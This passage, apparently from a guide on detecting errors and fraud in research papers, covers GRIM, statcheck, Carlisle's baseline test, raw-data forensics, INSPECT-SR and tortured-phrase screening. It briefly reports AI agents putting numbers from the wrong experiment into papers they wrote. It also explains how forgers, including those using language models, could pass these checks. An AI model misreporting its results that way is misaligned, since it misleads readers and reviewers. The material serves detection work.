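Because SPRITE searches at random, a failed search does not quite prove that no data set fits the reported numbers. CLOSURE, an algorithm in the software package *unsum*, lists every possible data set instead, although it can take much longer. In the package's demonstration, 130 people answer on a scale from 1 to 5, with a mean of 2.7 and an SD of 1.9. GRIM is useless for a sample that large, but CLOSURE finds 5,359 possible data sets. On average, 52% of the answers in them are 1s and 37% are 5s. If a paper presented such a mean and SD as evidence of moderate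 opinions, a reader would have good reason to ask for the data.

### Statcheck: recalculating a p-value

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below .05. Psychology papers normally print the p-value next to a test statistic, such as *t*, and the degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size. A reader can recalculate the p-value from the test statistic and degrees of freedom.

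Statcheck is a free program that checks p-values automatically. It converts an article to plain text, finds results reported in American Psychological Association style, recalculates each p-value and compares it with the printed one (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015, *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*). It marks a mismatch as an inconsistency, or as a gross inconsistency if the two p-values fall on opposite sides of .05.

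Rounding also affects statcheck's results. Suppose a paper reports "*t*(28) = 2.0, *p* < .05". A *t* of exactly 2 gives a p-value of .055, which is not significant. But a *t* printed as 2.0 could be as high as 2.05, which gives a p-value of .0498, so statcheck accepts the result. If the paper had reported 2.00 instead, every value that rounds to it would give a p-value above .05, and statcheck would report a gross inconsistency.

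Nuijten and colleagues compared statcheck with a manual check of 49 articles and found that it had read 67.5% of the results. It missed the rest mainly because it skips tables and results with extra figures inserted before the p-value. It flagged 56 of the 775 p-values it read. Eleven of those flags were false alarms on p-values that had been properly adjusted for running several tests. Another 11 concerned p-values printed as ".000", which is strictly impossible but usually just means a very small number. In this sample, at best about 80% of statcheck's flags were correct, or about 61% if the ".000" flags are also counted as false alarms.

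### How often published papers fail

Brown and Heathers looked at 260 recent articles in leading psychology journals. They could apply GRIM to only 71, of which 36 had at least one impossible mean and 16 had more than one. They requested the data behind 21 articles, received data for nine, and confirmed errors in all nine. This is good evidence that GRIM finds real mistakes, although authors who share their data may differ from those who refuse.

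Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight psychology journals and extracted 258,105 p-values from about 16,700 of them. *Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses* quotes their finding that 49.6% of these 16,700 articles contained at least one inconsistent p-value and 12.9% contained a gross inconsistency. It puts the rates for individual p-values at only 9.7% and 1.4%. The rates per article are much higher because a typical article contained 11 results that statcheck could read, and a single error was enough for the article to be counted.

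Gross inconsistencies were more common among p-values reported as significant than among those reported as non-significant. Random typing errors would not obviously produce that pattern. Some authors may round a p-value of .054 down to .05, or may check disappointing results more carefully than welcome ones.

Other samples give different rates. *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science* found at least one inconsistency in 63.0% of articles and a gross inconsistency in 20.5%. *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy* found at least one inconsistency in 67 of 173 articles (38.7%). Researchers know much less about fields outside psychology, partly because few journals elsewhere print results in the style statcheck can read.

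Failures this common cannot all be fraud. They can still distort a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies, because a wrong test statistic or standard deviation produces a wrong effect size.

### Why an honest paper can fail

A typing error is the simplest explanation for an impossible mean, but there are others. For example, a paper might report a mean of 5.19 from 28 people when one of them skipped the question. The correct *n* is then 27, and 140/27 rounds to 5.19. Papers often give the number of people who enrolled without saying how many answered each question, so a program that takes *n* from the abstract could wrongly flag many sound papers.

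Averaged scales have a similar effect. If each person's score is the average of three questions, the mean comes from 84 answers rather than 28, and 5.19 becomes possible because 436/84 rounds to it. With two questions per person, 5.19 is still impossible, so a reader has to know exactly how the authors built the score.

A public dispute arose over studies by Wisman and Shrira, who reported that men respond to the scent of women's sexual arousal. A critic mistakenly applied GRIM-style checks as though each man had given one rating per scent, and several means appeared impossible. Wisman and Shrira replied that each score combined two or three ratings. Some of the flagged means are possible when scores are combined this way, according to *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026).

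That commentary also warns against testing data that may not be whole numbers. Age is a common problem because some researchers record completed years and others calculate decimal years from a date of birth. A missing trailing zero can also change the result. For 16 people, a mean of 3.4 passes if the authors rounded to one decimal place, but fails if they dropped the zero from 3.40.

Whether a mean fails GRIM can depend on the rounding rule. In a trial of relaxation for cancer patients, with 40 people in each group, the reported mean self-esteem scores were 5.67 and 5.77. The nearest whole-number totals are 227 and 231, which give exactly 5.675 and 5.775. Conventional rounding turns these into 5.68 and 5.78, so both reported means fail. A program that rounds halves down, or cuts off the last digit, would print 5.67 and 5.77. The journal retracted the article after critics raised concerns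 about its data and p-values, but these two means would have been weak evidence by themselves.

GRIMMER adds another innocent explanation, that the authors used the wrong formula and divided by *n* instead of *n* − 1. Readers can test this too. For the 20 people with a mean of 3.45 and an SD of 1.21, dividing by *n* does not explain the result, because the sum of squares must be a whole number and would have to lie between 267.09 and 267.57.

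When statcheck flags a legitimate p-value, the usual causes are one-sided tests, which halve the p-value, and adjustments for multiple tests. The program accepts a result that would be correct as a one-sided test only if the article contains a term such as "one-tailed" or "directional".

### Do the checks separate fraud from sound work?

Very few studies have tested whether these checks can find fraud, as opposed to errors, in real papers. The most direct evidence comes from a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?* (Crone, 2025). Crone compared 70 psychology articles retracted for fabricated or falsified data with 366 unretracted controls on similar topics, mostly from the same journals and years.

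| Measure | Retracted articles | Controls |
|---|---:|---:|
| Means that failed GRIM | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Mean and SD pairs that failed GRIMMER | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Articles with a minor statcheck error | 55.8% | 66.2% |
| Articles with a gross statcheck error | 17.6% | 25.1% |
| Articles with a suspicious pattern of p-values | 0% | 3.1% |
| Median effect size (Cohen's *d*) | 0.95 | 0.57 |

GRIM and GRIMMER barely distinguished the retracted articles from the controls. If 3% of papers were fraudulent and the observed failure rates held, a mean that failed GRIM would have only about a 4% chance of coming from a fraudulent paper, up from 3%. Even that small increase is doubtful, because it rests on roughly 17 failed means in the retracted articles and 9 in the controls.

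Crone often had to estimate group sizes, for example by treating 50 participants in four groups as 12 per group, and suspects that wrong estimates hid some errors. But wrong estimates would more likely create apparent errors, because a mean from a small group usually fails GRIM when checked against the wrong *n*. They therefore don't easily explain why 98% of the means passed.

Statcheck found fewer errors in the retracted articles than in the controls. Crone suggests that forgers may take extra care to avoid suspicion, so very clean reporting could be a subtle sign of fabrication. Relying on that sign would be risky, because Statcheck could process only 34 of the retracted articles and careful, honest authors also report their results correctly. Another possible explanation is that many forgers invent the raw data and then analyse them with ordinary software, which calculates the statistics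 correctly.

The p-value analysis looks at how a paper's significant p-values are distributed between 0 and .05. A real effect tends to produce many values close to zero, while no effect produces an even spread. A pile-up just below .05 suggests that the authors invented results or tried many analyses until one was significant. The method flagged none of the retracted articles and about 3% of the controls. The trial was not entirely fair, because Crone included every p-value that statcheck had extracted, and many of these did not test the main hypotheses. But Crone also describes an earlier experiment in which the method did poorly. Hartgerink and colleagues asked psychologists to fabricate results and then tried to tell them from real ones.

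Effect sizes worked best in Crone's comparison. The typical effect, measured as Cohen's *d* (the difference between two group means divided by their standard deviation), was about two thirds larger in the retracted articles than in the controls. When Crone compared individual retracted articles with their own controls, 19 of the 36 that had enough data showed significantly larger effects, a sensitivity of 53% among the articles that could be tested, or 27% of all 70.

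Crone did not measure how often the same comparison flags sound articles, so its specificity is unknown. Some real effects are large. The sample is weighted heavily towards social psychology from 2005 to 2015 and includes papers by Diederik Stapel, who fabricated data for dozens of studies. An unusually large effect is a good reason to check a paper more closely, but the evidence does not support excluding a paper because of it.

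Crone's design may also undersell GRIM, because forgers whom investigators caught by other means may report their numbers differently from those nobody has caught.

### What a forger has to do to pass

A forger who makes up summary statistics directly runs a large risk of reporting impossible values. If they invent ten two-decimal means for groups of 28, the chance that all ten pass GRIM is 0.28¹⁰, or about three in a million.

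Inventing the individual answers is much safer for a forger. One who types 28 whole numbers into a spreadsheet and lets the software calculate the mean, SD and p-value will pass GRIM, GRIMMER and statcheck every time if they copy the results correctly. Anaya acknowledges this limit. To pass SPRITE as well, the invented answers need to stay on the scale and have a believable spread, and a modest effect size would avoid the warning sign that worked best for Crone. None of this takes much skill, but inventing a whole natural-looking data set is harder, and investigators have separate tests for raw data.

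A forger can also avoid the tests by reporting less. GRIM cannot catch impossible means reported to two decimals when a group has 100 or more members, and statcheck usually cannot read results in tables. Anaya wants journals to require more decimals, at least in supplementary files, and to request the raw data when a submission contains many errors. Requesting the data is more important, because an author who is only sent a list of impossible numbers can correct them and resubmit.

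Language models make it easy to invent whole tables of results. For *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) had GPT-4o write 976 fake papers on language technology and compared their tables with those in 1,012 real ones. The numbers in the real tables fitted together better. For example, one value might be the difference or percentage change between two others. A detector that combined such clues with how well a language model could predict the digits scored 0.987, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Three doctoral students who judged 50 tables by eye scored 0.66. The detector's score dropped to 0.883 on papers from the newer GPT-5.2, and it may do worse on later models. The models in the study made up the numbers directly. A forger who instead had a model write code to simulate an experiment would probably get tables with consistent numbers.

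Arithmetic also cannot show where an arithmetically possible number came from. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 256 numerical claims in papers written by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's own files but came from a different experiment, measure or run than the paper stated. A real mean reported for the wrong experiment can pass GRIM if both experiments have the same sample size, and finding the mistake requires the original files.

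## What do trial baseline tables and raw data reveal about fabrication?

A forger who invents individual answers and lets software calculate the means can pass every arithmetic check. In a randomised trial, investigators can also check two other sources. The paper normally includes a baseline table, which describes the patients before treatment and should follow a known statistical pattern. The trial should also have individual participant data, the raw records with one row per participant, where copying and invention leave many more traces.

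### How Carlisle's method works

In a randomised controlled trial, chance determines which treatment each patient receives. The baseline table gives each group's average age, weight, blood pressure and similar measurements from before treatment, so any difference between the groups in this table is due to chance. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist in Torquay, England, and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia* for 12 years, based a test for false data on this fact.

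If a trial's groups differ at baseline only by chance, a p-value comparing them is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. About a tenth of baseline p-values should be below .1, and another tenth above .9. Results after treatment have no pattern known in advance, because they depend on how well the treatment works. A baseline p-value near 0 means the groups differ more than they usually would by chance. A value near 1 means they are suspiciously alike, which can happen when someone makes up the data for both groups and underestimates how much real data vary.

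A single extreme value proves little, since one honest p-value in 20 is above .95. Carlisle therefore combines the p-values from all of a trial's continuous baseline variables, meaning measurements such as height rather than categories such as sex. Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, describe the procedure, which in outline runs as follows:

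1. Recalculate each variable's p-value from the printed means, SDs and group sizes, using standard tests and a computer simulation.
2. Keep whichever answer is closest to .5, which is the least suspicious one.
3. Convert each p-value to a z-score, the point on the standard normal curve that has that share of the curve below it.
4. Combine the *k* z-scores with Stouffer's formula:

*z* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₖ) / √*k*

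Suppose a trial reports five baseline variables with p-values of .97, .95, .98, .96 and .94. The z-scores are 1.88, 1.64, 2.05, 1.75 and 1.55, which add up to about 8.9. Dividing that sum by √5 gives a combined *z* of about 4. Properly randomised groups would be this alike only about once in 28,000 trials.

### Where the assumptions can fail

Dividing by √*k* is correct only if the variables are independent, and baseline variables rarely are. Heavier patients tend to have higher blood pressure, so groups that happen to match on weight will probably match fairly well on blood pressure, and the formula counts much of the same coincidence twice. If every pair of z-scores has a correlation of *r*, the correct divisor is √(*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*). With a correlation of 0.4, the divisor in the example rises from 2.24 to 3.61 and *z* falls to about 2.5, which raises the probability of the result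 from one in 28,000 to roughly one in 150.

In *Correlation among baseline variables yields non-uniformity of p-values*, Betensky and Chiou (2017) objected that an analysis of 33 trials from a single research team had dismissed correlation among baseline variables as unimportant without showing why. They did not dispute the fraud, which the lead researcher had admitted.

The shape of the data can also affect how baseline p-values are distributed. Bland (2013), in *Do Baseline P-Values Follow a Uniform Distribution in Randomised Trials?*, simulated trials in which nothing was wrong. Normally distributed measurements gave evenly spread p-values, but skewed measurements, with a long tail of high values, produced a pronounced hump. The p-values for categories such as sex were even more uneven, including in groups of 1,000. Later simulations by Bolland and colleagues, cited by Klang and Olsson,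 found that skewed data made little difference and that rounding mattered more. The two results may differ only in degree, because the averages of large groups are almost normally distributed even when the individual values are not.

Rounding averages can distort the p-value. If two groups of 50 patients have average ages of 53.6 and 54.4, with an SD of 10, the p-value is about .69. If the ages are rounded to whole years, both averages become 54 and the p-value calculated from the table is 1. Carlisle reduces this problem by using simulations and by keeping the p-value closest to .5.

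Authors also confuse the SD with the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of a mean and equals the SD divided by √*n*. If they print standard errors under the heading "SD", a group of 100 looks ten times less variable than it is, and ordinary differences between groups look impossibly large. Labelling SDs as standard errors makes the groups look too alike.

*Data integrity of 14 randomised controlled trials* (2024) addresses several of these objections by comparing the p-values in suspect trials with those from a large number of authentic trials, instead of assuming that p-values are evenly spread. This is a sensible improvement, although an average over many trials cannot reproduce the correlations in any particular one.

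### How the method exposed Yoshitaka Fujii

In his lecture *Can we trust the data?* (2024), Carlisle says that in 2003 he took over a review of drugs for nausea after surgery from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The finished review covered 737 trials, 68 of them by the Japanese anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii. Side effects in Fujii's trials were often oddly uniform. In one example, 3 of 40 patients had a headache in the placebo group, as did 3 of 40 in each of two drug groups.

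Peter Kranke, a German anaesthetist, had pointed out this pattern in a published letter in 2000, but nobody investigated. When Carlisle left Fujii's trials out of his review, the estimated effect of the drug granisetron changed. Cochrane's lawyers still decided that the main analysis should include the trials, because no journal had retracted them and Fujii might sue.

In 2010 Carlisle urged the editor of *Anaesthesia* to investigate Fujii's work, and the editor invited him to do it himself. In 2012 he published an analysis of 168 of Fujii's trials, in which 28 of 33 variables had distributions inconsistent with chance. The odds of the most extreme distribution arising by chance were below 1 in 10³³. An investigation followed, and by Carlisle's count journals have retracted 172 of Fujii's papers.

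The evidence against Fujii was so strong largely because he had published so much. A trial with a combined *z* of 1 is unremarkable, but 100 such trials by the same author together give a *z* of 100/√100, or 10. Carlisle has since written that it usually takes several trials to establish that baseline data are wrong.

The method has since exposed other authors. The Association of Anaesthetists' *Carlisle Method highlights new spate of data inaccuracies in medical trials* describes retracted papers by the Schietroma group that had informed World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines on giving patients oxygen around surgery. The WHO has revised the guidelines.

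### The survey of 5,087 trials

Carlisle's *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017) applied the method to 5,087 trials from six anaesthesia journals and two general medical journals, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. By chance, 10% of trials should have a p-value within .05 of 0 or 1. The actual share was 15.2% among unretracted trials and 43% among the 72 retracted ones.

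A much stricter threshold, 1 in 10,000, picked out 82 unretracted trials, where chance would produce about one. It missed most of the retracted trials, and seven of the eight it did pick out were by Fujii, whose work first showed that the method could succeed.

Carlisle listed fraud, honest error, correlation, stratified allocation (which deliberately balances the groups) and poor methods as possible explanations. The baseline data from PREDIMED, a Mediterranean diet trial, had a probability below 1 in 10²¹, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the paper and published a revised version. Yet Carlisle counts PREDIMED as the only case he had detected up to then in which the authors had not been deceitful.

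Forgers can also adapt. Retraction Watch (2017) quotes an editorial by John Loadsman and Tim McCulloch, who thought it would be "quite easy" for dishonest authors to avoid detection. Andrew Klein, the editor of *Anaesthesia*, replied that plagiarism software is freely available too and still catches many submissions every week. That is a fair point about careless forgers, but a careful one could invent a single pool of patients and have a computer divide them at random, which would make the baseline p-values as evenly spread as in an honest trial.

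Klang and Olsson applied the method to 568 trials from all areas of medicine that PubMed had indexed in 18 days of February 2022, and found that 26.2% were in the extreme 10%. The groups were too different in 18.3% of trials and too alike in 7.9%, while chance would give 5% each. Confusion between SDs and standard errors could explain 32 of the 149 extreme trials.

The excess of trials with groups that were too alike disappeared when Klang and Olsson assumed a correlation of 0.4 between all baseline variables, leaving only 3.3% of trials in that category. The excess of trials with groups that were too different shrank but remained, even with an implausibly high correlation of 0.8. Trials with more than seven baseline variables were also extreme much more often than the rest (34.6% against 18.9%). Correlation would produce this pattern, because the error in Stouffer's divisor grows with the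 number of variables. Many of the extreme trials probably do have a problem with their randomisation or reporting, but 26.2% is not an estimate of fraud.

A clean result doesn't guarantee that a trial is genuine either. Levayer and colleagues checked trials in spine journals, found no systematic sign of fraud and suggested that readers can generally assume such trials are genuine. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* (2025) objects that published data can show whether a paper is reliable, but that only an investigation can show why it isn't.

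### What to look for in raw data

A typical paper gives Carlisle five baseline variables, or ten means with their SDs. A typical spreadsheet from the same kind of trial has 89 rows, 49 columns and more than 4,500 cells. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) explains how he searches these spreadsheets.

He colours cells by value so that duplicates stand out, and plots each column in the order the authors supplied it to reveal repeated sequences. He then shuffles the values many times to see how often such a sequence would arise by chance. He also recalculates the paper's means and tests from the spreadsheet. Sometimes he deletes everything before the decimal point, because a forger who changes 61.3 to 72.3 may forget to change the .3.

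Copying can be hard to see. Carlisle found many copied segments in one spreadsheet of 536 rows and 91 columns only after sorting the rows by age, height and weight. He spent more than 24 hours on the spreadsheet, and by then *Anaesthesia* had published the trial. In another case, he noticed repeated sequences only at the paper's fourth revision. The authors said that an uncredited medical student had made up the data.

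Last digits can also suggest fabrication. If a measurement is precise enough, its final digit is close to random, so each digit from 0 to 9 should appear about 10% of the time. People who invent numbers tend to favour some digits. Suppose that among 200 values, the digits 3 and 7 appear 36 times each and the other eight digits 16 times each, when the expected count is 20. The chi-squared statistic, which is the sum of (observed − expected)² / expected over all ten digits, is then 32. Random digits would produce a value at least that high in only about 2 of every 10,000 data sets. Uneven digits can also have an innocent cause, such as nurses rounding blood pressure to a number ending in 0 or 5, which they often do.

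Correlations between variables are harder to fake than the values of a single variable. Taller people tend to weigh more, and a patient's measurements before and after treatment are usually similar. A forger who fills in one column at a time can easily miss these links. Crone describes a check that compares the correlations in a suspect data set with those from similar studies. The check depends on finding enough comparable studies and knowing which patients they enrolled.

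### Benford's law and its limits

Benford's law concerns first digits. In many collections of numbers, the share that begins with the digit *d* is

log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

The formula gives 30.1% for 1, 17.6% for 2 and 4.6% for 9. The astronomer Simon Newcomb first noticed the pattern in books of logarithm tables, according to *Tools of the data detective* (2025). Invented figures often don't follow the pattern, so auditors use it to look for financial fraud.

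Most clinical measurements don't follow Benford's law. Nearly every adult is between 100 and 199 centimetres tall, for example, so almost all genuine heights begin with 1. Few columns in a trial's spreadsheet meet the conditions Crone lists for the test. There should be at least 250 values, with a true zero, little rounding and a range of about 1 to 100,000, and they should not follow a normal, uniform or exponential distribution.

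Even on suitable data, the results depend on which test is used. *Investigating and preventing scientific misconduct using Benford's Law* (2023) found that one version of the chi-squared test did well at flagging data with known problems, while another version performed poorly and a third test was insensitive. An agent that applied Benford's law to every table it retrieved would flag many tables of genuine data.

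### How often raw data expose a false trial

Carlisle examined all 526 randomised trials submitted to *Anaesthesia* between February 2017 and March 2020. He had raw data for 153. He called a trial "zombie" if he thought its false data were bad enough that a journal would have retracted it.

| Carlisle's finding | Raw data available (153 trials) | No raw data (373 trials) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Some false data | 67 (44%) | 6 (2%) |
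| Fatally flawed ("zombie") | 40 (26%) | 3 (1%) |

The two groups of trials differed from the start. Until early 2019, Carlisle requested spreadsheets mainly from authors whose trials already looked suspicious. After that, the journal routinely requested them from the seven countries that submitted the most trials, including China, Egypt and India. But suspicion alone cannot explain the gap, because 59 of the 67 trials with false raw data came from the later period, when 43% of the 137 spreadsheets contained false data. The choice of countries may still make this rate unrepresentative of trials in general.

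"False" is also a broad label that covers copied patients, impossible values and wrong calculations, whether or not anybody meant to deceive. Carlisle made the judgements himself and admits that he trusted some authors less because of their earlier submissions. He also found some false data only on a second or third look, so the true rate could be higher or lower. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026) reports his 26% as trials with "fabricated data", which overstates his finding because his zombie category includes incompetence.

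The study also shows how often Carlisle's own baseline method can miss false data. Of the 73 trials with false data, 61 had unremarkable baseline tables, with a combined p-value above .01. A journal that requested raw data only after a suspicious baseline result would have missed at least 84% of these trials.

*Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024) searched 209 of the later submissions for warning signs that are easier to check. The journal had raw data for all 35 trials with fatal problems. These trials had slightly fewer authors than the others and all took place at a single centre, but nothing else reliably distinguished them. They were registered in advance about as often as the others (94% against 93%). Cochrane's Risk of Bias tool, the usual way to judge a trial's methods, did not separate them from trials with milder problems.

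An agent reading a published trial usually lacks the raw data, like an editor who receives a manuscript without the spreadsheet. Bramley and colleagues found no offer to share data in 84% of the manuscripts they examined. Trials with false data can also reach print after a journal rejects them. Carlisle found that 24 of the trials with false data, including 15 zombies, were later published, 21 of them in other journals.

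Asking researchers for their data can reveal problems. *Can I trust this paper?* (2025) recounts how the journal editor T. Miyakawa requested the data behind 41 papers whose results looked too good. The authors immediately withdrew 21 papers, and the journal rejected another 19 because the data were insufficient or did not match the results. These papers were already suspicious, and some researchers have legitimate reasons to withhold data, such as patient privacy.

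### Can language models invent convincing raw data?

In 2023 Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare had GPT-4 invent a trial of two corneal transplant operations. The data supported whichever conclusion a forger might want, but Matthias Wjst found seven flaws in them with a quick script (*Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?*). No values were missing, which almost never happens in a real trial. Some patients' names did not match their sex, many patients were exactly 17, and surgeons had apparently performed planned operations at weekends. The second and third digits of two variables were unevenly distributed.

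These mistakes are easy to correct once a forger knows about them. Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, tested this in November 2024 by having GPT-4o produce 12 data sets for fictional eye studies. The data failed 103 of 304 forensic tests (33.9%). In all 12 sets, names and sexes did not match, baseline visits fell on weekends and variables that should have been related had almost no correlation.

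The researchers then built a custom version of GPT-4o with detailed instructions for avoiding such errors. Four of its 12 data sets passed as authentic, while the other eight still had suspicious distributions or other problems. Together, the 12 sets failed only 14 of 304 tests (4.6%). Honest data would fail about 5% of statistical tests at the usual threshold, so that rate alone is little evidence of fabrication, although some checks, such as matching names to sexes, should never fail by chance.

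*Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets* (2025) reached a similar result, though its purpose was not deception. GPT-4o produced realistic records of surgical patients from a written description alone. When the researchers also gave it summary statistics from a real database, the invented records closely resembled the real ones. A forger can take such statistics from any published baseline table.

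Both studies used GPT-4o. Newer, more capable models probably need fewer instructions to avoid the same mistakes, so these results are best read as a lower limit on what a forger can now do. Statistical tests will probably keep catching careless forgers, but for careful ones the greater risk is records outside the spreadsheet. Wjst points out that an invented trial has no entry in a study registry and no backup data to show an investigator. Carlisle suggests that institutions track each measurement from the instrument to the analysis, which would let others check where the data came from even when the numbers look perfect.

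### INSPECT-SR: a structured judgement

Each test catches only some problems, so reviewers need a way to combine them. *INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that helps systematic reviewers decide whether to trust a randomised trial. The tool has 21 checks in four domains and needs only the published paper and related documents.

| Domain | Checks | Examples |
|---|---:|---|
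| Notices after publication | 3 | A retraction, or retractions of the team's other studies |
| Conduct, governance and transparency | 5 | Late registration, implausibly fast recruitment |
| Text and figures | 2 | Copied text or tables, manipulated images |
| Results | 11 | Implausible baseline data, impossible means, wrong p-values |

For each domain, the reviewer records no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns. The tool has no scoring formula, so a failed check does not automatically count against the trial. A retraction alone, however, is usually enough for serious concerns. The overall verdict should be at least as severe as the verdict for the worst domain. Wilkinson and colleagues advise reviewers to exclude trials with serious concerns and to run the analysis with and without those that raise some concerns. They stress that the tool does not diagnose fraud, because it generally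 cannot rule out an honest but fatal error.

The tool grew out of a longer list of 72 checks. In *Assessing the feasibility and impact of clinical trial trustworthiness checks* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025), volunteers applied these checks to 95 trials from 50 Cochrane reviews. They had some concerns about the authenticity of 25% of the trials and serious concerns about another 6%. Excluding both groups would have left 22% of the meta-analyses with no trials, although more than half of the analyses had only one trial to begin with. The concerns had no useful relationship with the reviews' existing Risk of Bias ratings, so reviewers cannot use those ratings in place of the checks.

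The trial run also showed the limits of these checks. Assessors judged that about a fifth of trials failed or possibly failed a check of their outcome statistics, but rounding probably caused some of the apparent errors. In 90% of cases, they found that testing the digits across an author's papers was infeasible. Completing the full list of checks took more than three hours for 42% of the trials.

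An expert survey and a series of meetings then cut the list to 21 checks. When 40 people tried the draft tool, the median time per trial was 45 minutes, and the middle half of testers took between 27 and 74 minutes. At the median speed, checking 30 trials would take one reviewer about 22.5 hours. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend two independent reviewers, which would bring the combined time to about 45 hours.

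These studies don't yet show how closely two reviewers using INSPECT-SR would agree. In the trial run, a second assessor checked the first one's work instead of judging the trial separately. In the later user test, 37 of the 40 testers thought their own judgements were reasonable, but this doesn't show whether another person would have reached the same verdict. Wilkinson and colleagues also warn against using retractions as the correct answers in a test of accuracy, because journals leave many unreliable trials unretracted. Testing an AI system that applied INSPECT-SR would therefore require comparing its judgements with those of several independent human reviewers, and its agreement with them with how often they agree among themselves.

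## How are paper-mill articles recognised?

A reviewer using INSPECT-SR needs about 45 minutes to assess one trial, which is far too slow for the millions of papers published each year. But paper mills produce articles in bulk and save effort by reusing sentences, images and experimental details. Software can search a whole literature for this repetition and for other mistakes people make when they write up experiments that nobody did.

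### Tortured phrases

A tortured phrase is an established term whose words have been replaced with wrong synonyms, usually using software, so that plagiarism detectors won't recognise copied text. For example, "breast cancer" becomes "bosom peril". By early October 2026, the physics publisher IOP Publishing had retracted nearly 100 conference papers that contained such phrases. One of them used "savvy lattices" for smart grids and "shrewd homes" for smart homes, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026).

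The best-known tool for finding these phrases is the Problematic Paper Screener, which the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac built in Toulouse. According to Cabanac's *Problematic Paper Screener*, it searches about 130 million publications every week. The Screener queries Dimensions, a database of scholarly literature, for suspect expressions called fingerprints. Some queries require a second term for context, so "bosom" counts only in an article that also contains "breast". The Screener's page *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature* lists 6,545 tortured phrases, although a 2025 conference abstract by Cabanac and colleagues gives more than 7,000.

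A single match is weak evidence. "Brain organization" is listed as a garbled form of "neural network", but many of the 25,353 papers it retrieves are presumably about how brains are organised. The fingerprint "corvus corone" may be a mangled name for the crow search algorithm, but it is also the scientific name of the carrion crow, so papers about birds could account for many of its 4,621 matches.

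The Screener therefore lists an article as tortured only if it contains at least five of the phrases, or one obvious one such as "sign to clamor" (signal to noise). A person still has to read each listed article. As of the June 29, 2026 update, listed articles made up only 3% of those with at least one match, according to the Problematic Paper Screener's *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector*.

Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues compared the Screener with a new program that looks for the same phrases directly in an article's text, in *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*. They ran the program on Hindawi articles from 2020 to 2022. The Screener had flagged 3,400 articles and the program flagged 2,455, with 1,948 flagged by both. In the first 200 results they examined, both methods had found the same expressions in 100 articles. Another 48 were false positives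 caused by the database's indexing and the Screener's queries, and 52 were misses, partly because the program skips figures, tables and references. The comparison doesn't measure how often an article that contains these phrases is fraudulent.

The Screener also detects articles that cite retracted work and text from SCIgen, a program that generates nonsensical computer science papers. Its list of "suspect" expressions includes "European distance" (for Euclidean distance) and "aneurysm cells", a cell line that doesn't exist. But the list also includes common typing errors such as "Fischer's exact" (for Fisher's exact), which matches 47,947 papers. An agent that rejected every paper with a suspect expression would throw out a lot of honest work because of spelling mistakes.

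Cabanac says the Screener played an important role in more than 1,000 retractions. It covers only published literature and doesn't accept uploads, but anyone can download the fingerprints and search a document for them.

### Wrong reagents and reused images

Experiments on genes often use short DNA or RNA sequences that match a particular gene, to copy it, detect it or switch it off. Authors print these sequences in their papers, and readers can check them against a public gene database. If a paper describes silencing one gene but the printed sequence matches another, or matches nothing in the human genome, the experiment can't have worked as described. Someone who fills in a template without understanding the biology can easily make this mistake, but so can an honest author who copies the wrong row from a spreadsheet.

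Cell lines, populations of cells that laboratories grow for years, allow a similar check. Some lines are misidentified, meaning they come from a different tissue or patient than their name suggests. Others are non-verifiable because nobody can find a record of their origin. Scancar and colleagues cite evidence that gastric cancer lines make up 25% of misidentified lines and liver cancer lines 15%, and that two of them, BGC-823 and BEL-7402, appear almost exclusively in papers from Chinese institutions. A laboratory can buy a misidentified line in good faith, so using one is weaker evidence of a paper mill than using a line that never existed.

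Images are often better evidence. A photograph may appear twice in one paper because someone mixed up files, but an innocent explanation is much less likely when the same photograph appears in papers by unrelated teams. Finding such matches requires a large collection of published images to compare against.

Investigators can use similarities in wording to choose which papers to check for duplicated images. *The landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* (2025) examines papers on RNA molecules that don't carry instructions for making proteins. The retracted and publicly criticised papers were often worded very similarly, and many other papers with similar text also contained suspicious image duplication. Studies of rarely investigated RNA molecules were more likely to be problematic, perhaps because there are few other results to contradict a false claim about them.

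### Odd authors and circular citations

Because mills sell places on author lists, their papers can bring together people who have never worked together. Scancar and colleagues cite a Russian mill that sold publications to more than 800 scholars at over 300 universities in at least 39 countries. An improbable combination of authors is suspicious when it recurs across many papers, since a single instance may be a new collaboration.

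A shared affiliation sometimes links paper-mill articles. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers with at least one co-author who listed the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network as an affiliation. The network is a suspected paper mill, and patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cite its papers. An agent that trusts papers because guidelines cite them would accept some of these.

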